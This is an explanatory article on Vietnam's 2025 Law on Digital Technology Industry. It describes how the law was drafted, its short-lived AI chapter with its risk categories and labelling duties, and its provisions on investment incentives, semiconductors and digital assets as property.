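# Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry and its AI provisions

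## What is the Law on Digital Technology Industry, and how was it made?

The Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15 (the DTI Law), is a Vietnamese statute on making digital products and supplying digital services. Vietnam's National Assembly passed it on 14 June 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is mainly industrial policy, with tax breaks, technology parks, training schemes, procurement preferences and support for semiconductor manufacturing. It also contained the country's first statutory rules on artificial intelligence, in a chapter of five articles. That chapter was in force only from 1 January to 28 February 2026, because a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence then repealed it. The provisions on industry, chips and digital assets (such as cryptocurrencies) remained in force.

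### Laws, decrees and circulars

Vietnam's National Assembly passes laws and resolutions that set the general rules, and its Standing Committee, which acts between sessions, can issue ordinances and resolutions of its own. Below them, the Government sets the details by decree, the Prime Minister by decision and each minister by circular. If two texts differ on the same matter, the one with higher legal force prevails, or the later one if the same body issued both. *Quốc hội thảo luận dự án Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, an account of the debate on the bill in the provincial newspaper Báo Kon Tum, quotes both rules from Article 156 of the law on legal documents as it stood in November 2024.

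The layers matter more than usual here because the Assembly settled so little itself. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) has 51 articles, and eleven of them require the Government to supply rules or criteria, on matters from who counts as "high-quality" personnel to nearly everything about managing digital assets. Three more articles call for a programme or strategy from the Prime Minister. Eight depend on lists, criteria or standards from the Minister of Science and Technology, and five on provincial People's Councils, the elected local assemblies, which decide how much support projects get from local budgets. As of June 2025, the statute required high-risk AI systems to meet "technical requirements" but did not specify them, and the duty to mark AI-made products covered only products on a list that the minister had not yet published.

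Under Article 51, for two years from the law's effective date, the Government is to issue its own texts to resolve difficulties that other statutes cause for the industry, where those statutes have not yet been amended. It then reports to the Standing Committee or, if a law or resolution of the full Assembly is involved, to the Assembly at its next session. The English translation is clumsy here, but the article is hard to read except as allowing the Government to depart from a statute by means of a lower-ranking text until the end of 2027. The ordinary rule on legal force would not allow this.

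### From the 2006 law to the vote

The DTI Law took over part of the 2006 Law on Information Technology. Phạm's *Vietnam must be in the leading group in digital technology* reports how Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, then Minister of Information and Communications, explained the plan to the Assembly. The 2006 law had three main parts. Legislators had already moved the part on network information security into a separate law in 2015. The part on industry would become the DTI Law, and the part on e-government would go into a third statute, after which the 2006 law "may cease to exist".

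The DTI Law therefore repeals only a small part of the older law. Article 49 annuls four of the older law's definitions and two sections of its third chapter. It also replaces "concentrated information technology zones" with "concentrated digital technology zones" in four other laws and three National Assembly resolutions, and existing zones convert automatically.

Thái (2024), writing in a journal for prosecutors while the bill was in preparation, argued that the old industry provisions used inconsistent concepts and categories, and that Vietnamese legislation did not define digital technology. The minister gave deputies a broader reason for replacing the provisions. He said that information technology processes information and mostly automates existing work, whereas digital technology processes data and draws new value from it, so that data becomes a means of production like land. This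 technical distinction is weak, since the databases of 2006 also processed data, and the statute does not adopt it. Article 3 defines digital technology as methods and tools for handling "digital information and data" together, and describes the digital technology industry as the next stage of the information technology industry.

Formal work on the law began well before AI was a pressing subject for legislators. Three Government resolutions, in May 2021, August 2021 and April 2022, assigned the law to the Ministry of Information and Communications, according to *Thúc đẩy phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số tại Việt Nam*, an article published in the electronics magazine Điện tử Ứng dụng during the consultation period. The ministry opened a draft of six chapters and 90 articles to public comment from 2 July to 2 September 2024.

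A later version, Draft 4.0, went to the Government in August 2024. The ministry wrote this draft, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2024), although it carries the Assembly's name. Its scope clause mentioned only the digital technology industry, but later provisions covered AI, semiconductors and crypto assets. They defined AI systems, banned their use for deception or discrimination, and included one short article on crypto assets. The draft also required Vietnamese owners of "critical" digital products to get state approval before selling or transferring them to foreign partners. Article 15 of the enacted law is milder and leaves restricted transfers entirely to the law on technology transfer.

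The Government submitted its bill to the Assembly on 25 September 2024. *Digital technology law to drive economic and technology breakthroughs* (Hồng Vinh, 2024) reports that the bill had eight chapters and 73 articles by the time the minister presented it to the Standing Committee on 8 October. The Assembly's law-making programme had scheduled the bill for first comments at the October 2024 session (published by Sở Nông nghiệp và Phát triển nông thôn Hà Nam, a provincial agriculture department). Deputy Prime Minister Lê Thành Long presented the bill to the full Assembly on 23 November, and deputies debated it on 30 November, the last day of the session.

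The National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment then took over the revision. Its *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2025) compared the Government's text with the committee's own for the Standing Committee in March 2025. The bill's sponsor also changed. Vietnam merged the Ministry of Information and Communications into the Ministry of Science and Technology that month, and by June *Law on Digital Technology Industry approved* (Bình Minh, 2025) named the latter as the ministry responsible for drafting. Article 5 makes that ministry answerable to the Government for the industry. The sponsor changed more in name than in direction, since Hùng became head of the merged ministry.

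According to Tô (2025), in *The law regulating the principles of developing and controlling artificial intelligence*, the version of the bill that reached the Assembly on 9 May 2025 had 57 articles, six more than the final text. On 14 June, 441 of the 445 deputies present voted in favour, or 99 per cent. Some reports, including *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) from the business association HKBAV, give an approval rate of 92.26 per cent. This is presumably the share of all 478 members of the Assembly, including those absent.

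### Why one law for chips, AI and digital assets

Long said the Ministry of Information and Communications had proposed adding digital assets and AI, and widening "integrated circuits" to "semiconductors" (Nhĩ Anh, 2024, *Law to embrace digital assets, AI, and semiconductors*). The wider term would cover every stage of chip manufacturing and match the national development strategy, according to VietNamNet's *Superior policies urgently needed for Vietnam's digital technology growth*.

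Officials argued for the law mainly on economic grounds. They wanted Vietnamese firms to move from assembly and outsourcing to designing products and mastering core technologies, including chips and AI. The sector was already large, with revenue estimated at $152 billion in Báo Công Thương's *Doanh thu công nghiệp công nghệ số ước đạt 152 tỷ USD*.

Hùng also told the Assembly that because AI and digital assets were new and still developing, the law should set general principles and leave the detail to the Government, which could adjust it faster. The Standing Committee similarly defended the treatment of digital assets as flexible, feasible and in line with international practice. An industrial statute with a few articles on each subject suited that approach and spared the Assembly a separate law on either. It also reduced legal certainty, since firms would have principles before they had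 rules. For AI, the reasoning held only briefly, as the Assembly passed a full AI statute in December 2025, before the DTI Law's own AI chapter had taken effect.

After the vote, officials began to justify the law by citing Party policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *National Assembly adopts Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) presents the law as carrying out many aspects of Resolutions 57 and 68 of the Politburo, the leading body of the Communist Party. Both resolutions came after the bill, the first in December 2024 and the second in May 2025. They may well have shaped the revisions, but they cannot explain why the ministry wrote the bill or why it included AI and chips.

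VietnamPlus' *Law on Digital Technology Industry to drive Vietnam's breakthrough development* lists two targets for the law that are not in the statute: 150,000 digital technology firms by 2035 and growth at two to three times the rate of GDP. Both the ministry and VietnamPlus call Vietnam the first country in the world with a dedicated law on the digital technology industry. In November 2024 the minister had placed Vietnam only in the "first group of countries". The claim to be first depends a good deal on the law's title, since the United States had already legislated for chips and the European Union for AI.

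### What deputies and business groups wanted changed

Most of the criticism concerned overlaps and gaps, and hardly anyone opposed having the law. Nguyễn (2024), in *Góp ý dự án Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, spoke for the American Chamber of Commerce in Vietnam at a consultation workshop. She welcomed the changes the ministry had already made for business but warned of confusion with existing statutes, especially in the definitions and rules on digital data. Draft 4.0 had three articles on data, one of which removed properly de-identified data from the category of personal data. The enacted law has two, with nothing on de-identification, and Article 10 refers firms to the general legislation on data and personal data. The cut reduced the overlap, but it is unclear whether the chamber's comments caused the change.

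Copyright owners gained less from the drafting process. *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số cần bảo hộ nội dung* (Thời báo Ngân hàng, 2024) reported that IFPI, the record industry's international federation, asked for amendments in September 2024 because some AI developers were using protected works unlawfully. The final text bans intellectual property infringement in the industry in general terms, much as Draft 4.0 did, and has no rule on using copyrighted works to train AI.

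Deputy Trần Hoàng Ngân of Ho Chi Minh City wanted the law to specify in detail which data are state secrets and which data nobody may trade, according to Báo Công Thương. The enacted law contains no such list. Deputy Phạm Đình Thanh of Kon Tum province cited the Government's finding that the workforce did not meet the needs of high-technology industries, and proposed a pilot scheme to send good students abroad for training each year. The enacted law provides for scholarships but does not include his scheme.

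The reviewing committee, which then revised the bill, had more success. Its chairman, Lê Quang Huy, supported the draft but wanted provisions on AI risks and ethics, and a mechanism for Vietnamese firms to use state data in AI research. The committee also asked for changes to controlled testing, the "sandbox" in which firms try out products under relaxed rules. It wanted limits to protect consumers and markets, exemptions from civil, administrative and criminal liability, and coverage of all digital technology products. The bill had covered only "convergence" products, which combine several technologies. The broader coverage is in Article 8, and Article 4 promises liability exemptions, though without the committee's detail. The AI chapter includes principles for AI but not the state-data mechanism.

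### Structure, scope and start dates

The final law has six chapters. Articles 1 to 12 set out general provisions, and Articles 13 to 35, by far the longest chapter, cover industrial development. Semiconductors follow in Articles 36 to 40, AI in 41 to 45 and digital assets in 46 to 48. The last three articles cover implementation. Semiconductors, AI and digital assets drew most of the attention, but they take up 13 articles in total, compared with 23 for industrial development.

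Article 1 now names semiconductors, AI and digital assets in the scope clause. Article 2 covers domestic and foreign organisations and individuals that engage in the digital technology industry in Vietnam or have some involvement in it, whatever their size and whether or not they have a local office. The law excludes activities that serve "solely" national defence, security or cipher work to protect state secrets, so on a plain reading it still covers a product with both military and civilian customers.

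Three articles, all about money, took effect early, on 1 July 2025. Article 11 lists the industry's sources of finance, Article 28 sets out investment incentives, and Article 29 supports start-up projects. The early start was only partial, because some of the Article 28 incentives go to makers of "key" digital technology products. The minister's power to list those products comes from Article 14, which took effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2026.

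Article 50 also contains a rule for conflicts with other legislation. Under Draft 4.0, the DTI Law would have prevailed over any other law or Assembly resolution on the same matter, and a later law could depart from it only by an express provision. Thanh objected in the November debate that Article 156 already settled such conflicts and that every new law should simply refer to it. The Assembly kept a special rule but changed it. Under the final version, the DTI Law prevails unless another text offers more favourable treatment, in which case the beneficiary takes the best terms available.

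The first half of that rule adds little when the DTI Law conflicts with an older law, because the later law would prevail anyway. It creates real doubt when the conflict is with a newer law, because the general principle favours the later statute while Article 50 favours the DTI Law. Draft 4.0 included a sentence telling future legislators how to override it, but that sentence was removed. An investor whose tax break shrinks under a later law could therefore argue either way about which law applies. The question hardly arose for AI, because the Assembly repealed the whole AI chapter and left no competing rules.

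## What did the AI chapter require, and of whom?

The AI chapter of the DTI Law had five articles. Outside the chapter, Article 3 defined AI and Article 12 banned harmful uses of it. According to *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, a spring 2025 article on the bill from dientuungdung.vn, the chapter aimed to encourage the use of AI while reducing its risks to people and society. It dealt mainly with risk, though, and most of the measures to encourage AI use were elsewhere in the law.

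### What counted as AI, and what the law banned

Article 3.9 defined AI systems as machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. They infer from input data to produce predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that may affect the physical or digital environment. A chatbot and a model that predicts which borrowers will default both fit this definition, but a spreadsheet that applies formulas written by a person probably does not.

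The definition's wording closely follows the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, but seems to treat adaptiveness as part of the design, whereas the EU definition makes it optional. The DTI Law also described AI systems as "digital technology products that integrate hardware, software, and data", which has no counterpart in the EU definition. This description brought AI within the law's support for digital products, but it poorly describes a model sold purely as software.

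Article 12.6 prohibited anyone from using, providing or deploying AI to infringe national interests, security, public order, human rights or the lawful rights of organisations and individuals, or to undermine "fine customs and traditions". It listed the interests it protected, whereas the EU AI Act names the practices it bans, such as most emotion recognition at work. A call centre in Hanoi could not have told from Article 12.6 whether it was allowed to monitor its staff's moods with AI. The ban also seems to have required a harmful purpose, which would exclude accidental harm. Much of what it banned was illegal anyway, since Article 12.3 forbids using any digital product to break the law. Article 12.6 was still the only AI-specific rule in the statute that bound ordinary users.

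### Seven principles for every system

The principles in Article 41 applied to all AI, from spam filters to diagnostic tools. AI had to serve human prosperity and happiness, ensure fair access, and respect rights and ethical and national values. It had to be transparent, accountable and explainable, and remain under human control. The other five principles required cybersecurity, compliance with data and personal data law, the ability to control algorithms and models, control of risks throughout a system's life cycle, and compliance with consumer protection and other relevant law.

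Two of the seven principles mostly repeated duties under other statutes. Explainability and life-cycle risk control required more, but the law contained no test for compliance with either. Many modern AI models compute their outputs using millions or billions of learned numerical weights, and even their developers can often explain a particular output only roughly. Article 41 did not specify how much explanation was enough or who was entitled to it. Ministers were to issue guidance on the principles for their own sectors, "based on actual situations" and with no deadline.

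Article 42 put obligations only on the state. The Ministry of Science and Technology had to draft a strategy for AI research, development and application, with an annual plan, for the Prime Minister to issue.

### High-risk systems and systems with significant impacts

Article 43 picked out two categories for stricter treatment. A high-risk AI system was one that, in certain uses, could cause serious risk or harm to health, rights, lawful interests, public benefits, or social order and safety. A system escaped this category if it

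- performed one or several specific tasks with a limited scope of impact;
- supported people in optimising the results of their work; or
- checked finished human work for errors and did not replace human decisions.

The EU AI Act has similar exceptions, but they are narrower. One covers a "narrow procedural task", and another covers improving work that a person has already completed. The Vietnamese exclusion for AI that supports people applied at any stage of the work. The EU AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit assessment. The DTI Law had no such list, so firms had to judge for themselves how serious a possible harm was.

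The law defined an AI system with significant impacts as a multi-purpose system with many users, a large number of parameters (the learned weights) and a large volume of data. Lawmakers presumably had general assistants such as ChatGPT in mind. The article set no numerical thresholds. In the EU, a model is presumed to fall into the nearest category, general-purpose models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because the Vietnamese test also depended on the number of users, it left out a very capable model that only a few customers used.

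Article 43.3 listed six kinds of "management requirements" for both categories: technical requirements, transparency in storing and providing information, data governance, supervision and inspection, cybersecurity, and "other necessary requirements". The Government was to set the details for each sector. The chapter did not require state approval before launch, or a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements).

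Articles 34 and 35, outside the AI chapter, added a reporting duty. The national database on the digital technology industry was to include information on high-risk systems, systems with significant impacts and AI-made products that had to carry marks. Organisations and individuals in the industry had to submit their information every quarter, or when an authority asked for it. The database was something like a register of regulated AI, but it relied on firms first deciding that their own systems belonged in it.

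### Notices and identification marks

Under Article 44.1, an AI system that interacted directly with people had to tell them that they were dealing with AI, unless they clearly knew already. A customer-service chatbot with a human name and photograph would have needed a notice, but an app sold as an AI assistant probably would not have.

Article 44.2 required digital products on a ministerial list of AI-made products to carry an identification mark that users "or machines" could recognise. An invisible watermark that only software could detect would therefore have satisfied the rule, even though a viewer of a fake video could not have seen it. The minister was responsible for the list and for checking compliance with the notice and marking rules.

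### Who owed what under Article 45

Article 45 divided these duties among three groups. Developers research and develop AI systems, providers put them on the market under their own brands, and deployers have the authority to manage them. The English translation calls deployers "subject matters of the implementation". A company could belong to more than one group.

| Duty | Developer | Provider | Deployer |
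|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in Article 41 | All seven | All seven | Six, without the capacity to control algorithms and models |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI (Article 44.1) | No | Yes | No |
| Marking listed AI-made products (Article 44.2) | No | Yes | No |
| Management requirements for high-risk systems and systems with significant impacts (Article 43.3) | No | Yes | Yes |

Article 45.4 required deployers to follow every principle in Article 41.1 except point đ, on controlling algorithms and models. It listed points a, b, c, d, e and g, which an English reader could take as omitting f. Vietnamese legal lettering has no f, and puts đ (printed as "dd" in the translation) between d and e. The exemption makes sense because a hospital that licenses a diagnostic model usually cannot inspect or change its weights. The hospital still had to keep the AI under human control, as point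 b required. Deployers also had to follow their ministry's guidance on the principles, a duty Article 45 expressly mentioned only for them.

Giving the notice and marking duties to providers alone is harder to defend. The business that runs a chatbot is often best placed to tell customers about it, but under Article 45 it had no duty to do so unless it also counted as the provider. A system that a company built for its own use might have had no provider, because nobody had put it on the market.

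### Which duties applied during the 59 days

The ban, the principles and the notice rule needed no implementing rules and applied from 1 January 2026. The management requirements could not be followed without a government decree defining them, and the marking duty covered nothing without the minister's list.

The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) came out on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. Its scope clause covers Articles 8, 13, 19 and 20 of the DTI Law, on controlled testing, industry activities, high-quality personnel and digital talent, but not Article 43.

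Neither another decree on the management requirements nor the ministerial list seems to have appeared before the repeal. By then officials had little reason to write them, since the AI Law was about to replace the DTI Law's AI provisions, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's law-firm briefing *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. The management requirements and the marking duty most likely never had any practical effect.

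### A bank's loan-scoring system

Suppose a Vietnamese bank buys a loan-scoring system from a software company that built it and sells it under its own brand. The company is both developer and provider, and the bank is the deployer. The system uses patterns learned from past loans to estimate an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and repayment history. At first, a loan officer reads the score with the rest of the file and makes the decision. Later, the bank lets the system approve or refuse consumer loans on its own.

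Both versions meet the definition of an AI system. Neither is an AI system with significant impacts, because loan scoring is a single purpose. Whether either is high-risk depends first on how serious the possible harm is. A wrong or discriminatory refusal can harm someone's lawful interests, but the law did not define "serious", and the bank could argue that one refused consumer loan does not qualify. If the harm is serious enough, a version is high-risk unless an exclusion applies.

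As long as the officer makes the decision, the bank could probably rely on the exclusion for systems that support people in optimising their work. That exclusion did not require the officer to assess the score independently. An officer with forty files to clear in a day might follow the system almost every time, and the bank could still describe the system as support. The words about not replacing human decisions appear only in the error-checking exclusion, which would fit if the system looked for mistakes after the officer had decided, but here the score comes first.

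The bank could also argue that scoring loans is a specific task with a limited scope of impact. The task is specific, but its impact is harder to judge because the article did not specify whether impact depended on the number of people affected or on how much each stood to lose. If the number of people matters, the same software could be high-risk at a national bank and exempt at a small lender.

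If the system decides alone, the bank can no longer argue that it only supports an officer or checks finished human work. The bank could still argue that the system has limited impact, but that argument is weak for a bank with thousands of applicants. The automatic version would therefore most likely be high-risk. The EU AI Act would treat both versions as high-risk, because it lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and allows no exceptions for listed systems that profile people.

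In January and February 2026, the classification would have made almost no difference, because the management requirements had no content. The bank had to follow the same six principles either way, though human control is easier to demonstrate when an officer makes the decision. An applicant who dealt only with the officer would have had no right to a notice, because the system did not interact with them directly. If the system delivered its decision through the bank's app, the notice rule arguably applied, but the software company had the duty to give notice. The AI chapter gave a refused applicant no right to an explanation or a human review.

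### What changed between the spring draft and the final text

The refused applicant would have been better off under the draft of 29 April 2025, which required providers and deployers to set up a way to receive and handle requests from the people and organisations concerned. Deployers would also have had to ensure human oversight and keep the system within its permitted purpose and scope, while providers would have had to assess and manage risks and monitor the system's safety. The final text replaced all of these specific duties with cross-references to Articles 41, 43 and 44.

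There were arguments for the cut. The draft's duties applied whatever the level of risk, so the maker of a simple spam filter would have needed a risk assessment and a procedure for requests. Several duties also repeated data protection, consumer or intellectual property law. But the duties on risk assessment and human oversight could have applied immediately, without a decree. Their nearest equivalents in the final text were broad principles and the unfinished list in Article 43.3.

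Deployers gained most from the revision. The draft had also made them responsible for identification marks and had held them to every principle. The final text separated control of algorithms from transparency and explainability, which the draft had listed in the same point, and this made it possible to exempt deployers from that principle alone. The final text also dropped users from the list of responsible parties, where the draft had included them as a fourth group with a duty to follow the principles and use AI lawfully.

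The prohibition became more general in the final version. The April version banned AI for enticement, fraud or discrimination, for violating privacy or human rights, and for acting "against humanity". The last of these would be hard to enforce, but fraud and discrimination are recognisable acts, and the final list of protected interests is less precise. The definition of AI moved closer to international usage. The draft had described AI as a product that analyses data automatically to meet objectives set by people, and the final version also allowed for implicit objectives.

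The number of principles rose from six to seven. The revisers removed energy saving, environmental protection, responsible innovation and international cooperation, and added compliance with data and consumer law. They barely changed the weakest parts of Article 43, which are the three exclusions and the description of systems with significant impacts.

### Criticisms, and the case for flexibility

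The exclusions were probably the chapter's worst flaw. Much of the AI in hospitals, recruitment and public administration provides recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision, so vendors of some of the most consequential systems could have claimed an exclusion by describing their products as support for human work. A better rule would have depended on whether the person had the time, information and authority to disagree with the system.

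The law also set no threshold for "significant impacts", so a provider with two million users in Vietnam could not know whether that was "large". Hùng's case for leaving the detail to the Government seems strong here, because developers keep finding ways to make smaller models do what once needed bigger ones, and a parameter limit fixed in statute would soon be out of date. But Article 43.4 directed the Government to elaborate only on the management requirements. It gave no express power to clarify the exclusions or define "large", so the vaguest parts of the law were also the least flexible. The EU regulation instead states a number and allows the European Commission to change it.

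The AI chapter also contained no penalties. Vietnamese laws generally leave the amounts of administrative fines to government decrees, and breaches of data or consumer law carry their own sanctions. But the omission left a gap for duties that existed only in the AI chapter. The minister could check whether a chatbot carried a notice, but the chapter did not set out what would happen to a provider that left it off. The April draft had listed the handling of violations among the management requirements, but the final text removed it.

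Flexibility is easier to defend for the management requirements themselves. A system that reads X-rays and one that scores loans need different tests, and the Assembly was poorly placed to write either. Light duties also suited a statute under which AI was to receive the state's "highest preferential policies" (Article 4.7), and they spared small Vietnamese firms the cost of compliance departments. But those firms still had to work out whether their products were high-risk without a list of uses, figures or official guidance.

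## What does the law do for industry, semiconductors and digital assets?

The repeal of the AI chapter did not change the DTI Law's support for companies that develop AI. Most of that support depends on other statutes. The DTI Law identifies which activities qualify for favourable treatment, and the laws on investment, tax, land and customs determine the benefits. Apart from a five-year tax exemption for skilled staff, the DTI Law specifies almost no rates or amounts.

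### Investment, tax and customs preferences

Under Article 28.1, anyone who makes digital products or provides digital services qualifies for investment incentives. Article 28.2 covers a narrower group: "key" digital products and services, software, AI systems, semiconductor chips and AI data centres. The English translation of the National Assembly's text describes both groups' incentives in the same words. But the second list presumably gives access to the Investment Law's higher class of "special" incentives, since it would otherwise have no purpose.

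The rest of Article 28 gives particular kinds of project help with corporate tax and land costs, direct grants from local budgets towards factories and equipment, and priority treatment at customs. AI data centres can get all of these, but only "large-scale" ones qualify for the tax and land benefits, and AI developers get less support than data centres.

| Measure | AI developers | AI data centres | Chip projects |
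|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured investment class (Article 28.2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project-level tax and land incentives (Article 28.3) | Not named | Large-scale only | Yes |
| Local grants for buildings and equipment (Article 28.4) | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Customs priority (Article 28.5) | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Local help with hiring and training costs (Article 18.3) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
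| Income-tax exemption for skilled project staff (Article 49.3) | Yes | Not named | Yes |

The law therefore subsidises the buildings and machines that AI runs on more directly than the work of making AI systems. A developer can still get the project-level benefits if the minister puts its product on the list of key digital products, and Article 16 lets companies deduct more from their taxable income than they spent on digital research. The statute does not define "AI data centre" or "large-scale", so it is unclear which data centres qualify, especially since most large ones now run some AI.

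The corporate income tax law, which the Assembly passed on the same day as the DTI Law, sets the tax rates. The ordinary rate is 20 per cent, but companies in favoured sectors, including software, chips and AI data centres, can pay 10 per cent for 15 years. The Assembly replaced the Investment Law in December 2025, and because Article 28 refers to investment law without naming a version, it now refers to the new one. Legislators can raise or lower these benefits without amending the DTI Law, although Article 50 gives investors some basis for arguing that they should keep the better terms.

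According to the law firm Rahmat Lim (2025), the funding articles took effect early, in July 2025, to make support available before the rest of the law applied. This was optimistic for grants, because each provincial People's Council first has to set its own criteria, procedures and amounts. Two identical data centres in neighbouring provinces may therefore receive different amounts.

Article 29 puts start-ups in the special incentive class and allows them grants from local budgets or from the national Digital Technology Industry Development Programme. The grants can pay for training, recruitment, research and pilot production, advice, and buying or improving technology. An AI start-up can seek this support without waiting for the minister's list of key products.

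### Technology zones and state buyers

A concentrated digital technology zone is a site set aside for digital companies, with shared laboratories, offices, data centres and networks. Under Article 24, zones get the investment incentives that Vietnam normally reserves for areas with "extremely disadvantaged socio-economic conditions", such as remote mountain districts, even if the zone is in the middle of Ho Chi Minh City. Companies in a zone can get reductions in land charges, and the state may pay for roads, power, water and bus services to the site.

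Provinces can also recognise an existing site as a zone if it meets criteria on function, size, planning and personnel. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 354/2025/ND-CP on concentrated digital technology zones* (2025) came out on 31 December 2025, just before the law's main start date.

When choosing contractors, state agencies are to favour digital products that meet the minister's requirements. For key tasks in the national digital transformation, Article 31 also lets agencies use direct contracting, picking a supplier without an open tender. Direct contracting can give a young Vietnamese company its first large customer, but it can also protect a well-connected supplier from competition. The article's only safeguard is a reference to the law on bidding.

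Article 26 protects customers rather than suppliers. It prohibits digital companies from using commercial or technical barriers to stop customers from storing their own data or moving to a competitor. A business that uses a cloud AI service could rely on this rule if the provider made it difficult to leave.

### Tax exemption and residence for skilled staff

"High-quality" digital technology staff pay no personal income tax on qualifying salaries for five years. The income must come from work in a digital technology zone, from projects to develop or produce key digital products, chips or AI systems, or from training others for the industry. An AI engineer can therefore qualify for the exemption anywhere in the country, while someone who writes accounting software may need to work in a zone.

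Foreigners in this group get five-year residence cards, which the authorities can extend, and their spouses and children under 18 get cards of the same length. Article 49 also adds these foreigners to the Labour Code's list of people who do not need a work permit. Vietnamese specialists can join the civil service without an entrance exam.

Decree 353/2025, from the Government of Vietnam, sets out who counts as high-quality. Employees of digital companies qualify mainly on income, averaged over the past two years:

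- Vietnamese citizens need at least five times Vietnam's GDP per person.
- Foreigners working in a developed country need at least three times that country's GDP per person.
- Other foreigners need at least five times the GDP per person of the country where they work.

Vietnam's GDP per person is about $5,000, so a Vietnamese engineer qualifies with a salary of roughly $25,000 a year, which is senior but not exceptional pay in Hanoi. An engineer in the United States would need more than $250,000. A foreigner already working in Vietnam seems to face the same $25,000 threshold as a citizen. The rule is therefore hardest to meet for specialists still working in rich countries, the people the law is most clearly meant to attract.

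The head of a digital company with annual revenue of VND 26 trillion (about $1 billion) also qualifies, as does anyone who recently graduated with distinction in computing from one of the world's top 500 universities. Under the decree, a single article in a top-quartile scientific journal within the past five years counts as an "outstanding contribution", a standard many academics could meet.

The tax exemption is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, the five years run from the date a person first signs a contract with a Vietnamese employer or client. On a literal reading, an engineer who first did so in 2018 gets no exemption, while a colleague returning from abroad gets the full five years. Second, Article 49 created the exemption by amending the 2007 law on personal income tax, which the Assembly replaced in December 2025. Article 19 provides only the incentives available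 under tax law, so the exemption continues only to the extent that the new tax law repeats it.

### Testing under relaxed rules

Decree 353 also sets detailed rules for the sandbox. Article 8 of the law opened controlled testing to all digital technology products, as the reviewing committee had wanted. The decree narrows it again, to products that combine different digital technologies or combine digital technology with another sector's products. The product must also be innovative, and current law must either leave its use unregulated or hinder it.

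A provincial People's Committee can approve a test within its province, and a ministry approves tests that cover two or more provinces. Approval lasts up to three years and can be extended once for up to three more. The authority can suspend a test if something goes wrong, and it ends the test early if the company has neither fixed the problem nor adopted a plan to fix it within 30 days. These are sensible limits for trials that involve real customers. The requirement that a product combine technologies is harder to justify, because a product built on a single technology can conflict with an outdated rule just as easily.

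### Semiconductors

Vietnam mostly packages and tests chips that other countries design and manufacture. Articles 36 to 40 aim to extend the industry to design and production. The Ministry of Science and Technology drafts a national semiconductor strategy for the Prime Minister to issue. Vietnam already had such a strategy from September 2024, so here the law mainly gave an existing policy a statutory basis. That strategy's targets for 2030 are at least 100 design companies, one small chip factory and ten packaging and testing plants.

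Chip designers can get money from local budgets or national technology funds for training, research, trial production and equipment. Design is a better starting point for Vietnam than manufacturing because it needs engineers and expensive software but not a factory costing billions of dollars.

Article 39 lets manufacturers import used production lines and machines if they prove that the equipment meets the minister's criteria. Vietnam generally restricts imports of old machinery to keep out obsolete and polluting equipment. Chip-making is a reasonable exception, because factories around the world use second-hand tools to make older types of chip, which cars and household appliances still need in large numbers.

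Article 40 extends most of the benefits for chip projects to companies that supply materials or components directly to chip production, packaging or testing projects. A company that sells cleaning chemicals to a packaging plant can qualify, but the company that supplies the raw ingredients for those chemicals cannot. Makers of electronic devices can get corporate tax incentives if they meet the minister's criteria.

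The same article covers "on-site" exports, in which a foreign buyer buys goods from one factory in Vietnam and has them delivered to another. The goods count as exported and re-imported although they never leave the country. Customs law governs the procedure, and Article 40 protects the foreign buyer's income from double taxation. This matters for chips because a component can pass through several companies' plants before it reaches a finished device.

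Decree 353 sets no amounts or thresholds for any of this support, and its clause on semiconductors only refers back to Articles 39 and 40. The value of the support therefore depends on provincial councils, ministerial lists and tax law. A foreign chip company comparing Vietnam with Malaysia could not calculate its subsidy from the DTI Law and this decree alone.

### Digital assets as property

Before the DTI Law, Vietnamese courts had no clear basis for treating cryptocurrency as property. In 2017 a court in Bến Tre province cancelled a bitcoin trader's tax bill of about VND 2.6 billion because the law did not recognise virtual currency as an asset. Owners had the same problem when someone stole their coins or a business partner refused to return them.

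Article 46 defines digital assets as "assets as defined under the Civil Code" that exist as digital data and that people create, issue, store, transfer and authenticate with digital technology. The wording is slightly circular, since the Civil Code's list of property covers things, money, valuable papers and property rights but has no digital category. The definition is evidently meant to treat digital assets as property, so an owner should now be able to sue for the return of a digital asset, leave it to an heir or include it in a contract, and a creditor should be able to claim it. Recognition as property does not make bitcoin legal tender, and shops are still not allowed to accept it as payment.

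The law names two types of digital asset. Virtual assets are those that people can use for exchange or investment, and crypto assets are those that rely on cryptography or similar technology for authentication. Bitcoin fits both definitions, while tradable points in an online game might fit only the first. The overlap seems deliberate, because Article 47 allows classification by more than one criterion. It could still cause problems if the Government later writes different rules for each type.

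Both definitions exclude securities, digital forms of official currency and other financial assets, so a digital token that represents a company share falls under securities law. Stablecoins, privately issued tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, are harder to classify. They are not official currency, but some give the holder a claim on the issuer that closely resembles a financial asset.

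Article 48 leaves nearly everything else to the Government, including how people establish ownership, what rights the parties have, and how to prevent money laundering. It mentions business conditions only for crypto asset services, so a company trading other virtual assets does not yet know whether it will need a licence.

### The pilot crypto market

The Government began regulating crypto before the digital-asset chapter took effect. Its Resolution 05/2025/NQ-CP of 9 September 2025 set up a five-year pilot market under the Ministry of Finance, which licenses the companies that run trading platforms. Each company needs at least VND 10 trillion (about $380 million) in capital. Institutions must contribute at least 65 per cent of it, and more than 35 per cent must come from at least two banks, securities companies, fund managers, insurers or technology companies. Foreign investors may own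 no more than 49 per cent of a licensed company.

These conditions should keep out undercapitalised exchanges that might collapse and lose their customers' money. They also restrict the market to banks, conglomerates and their partners, making it practically impossible for a crypto start-up to enter.

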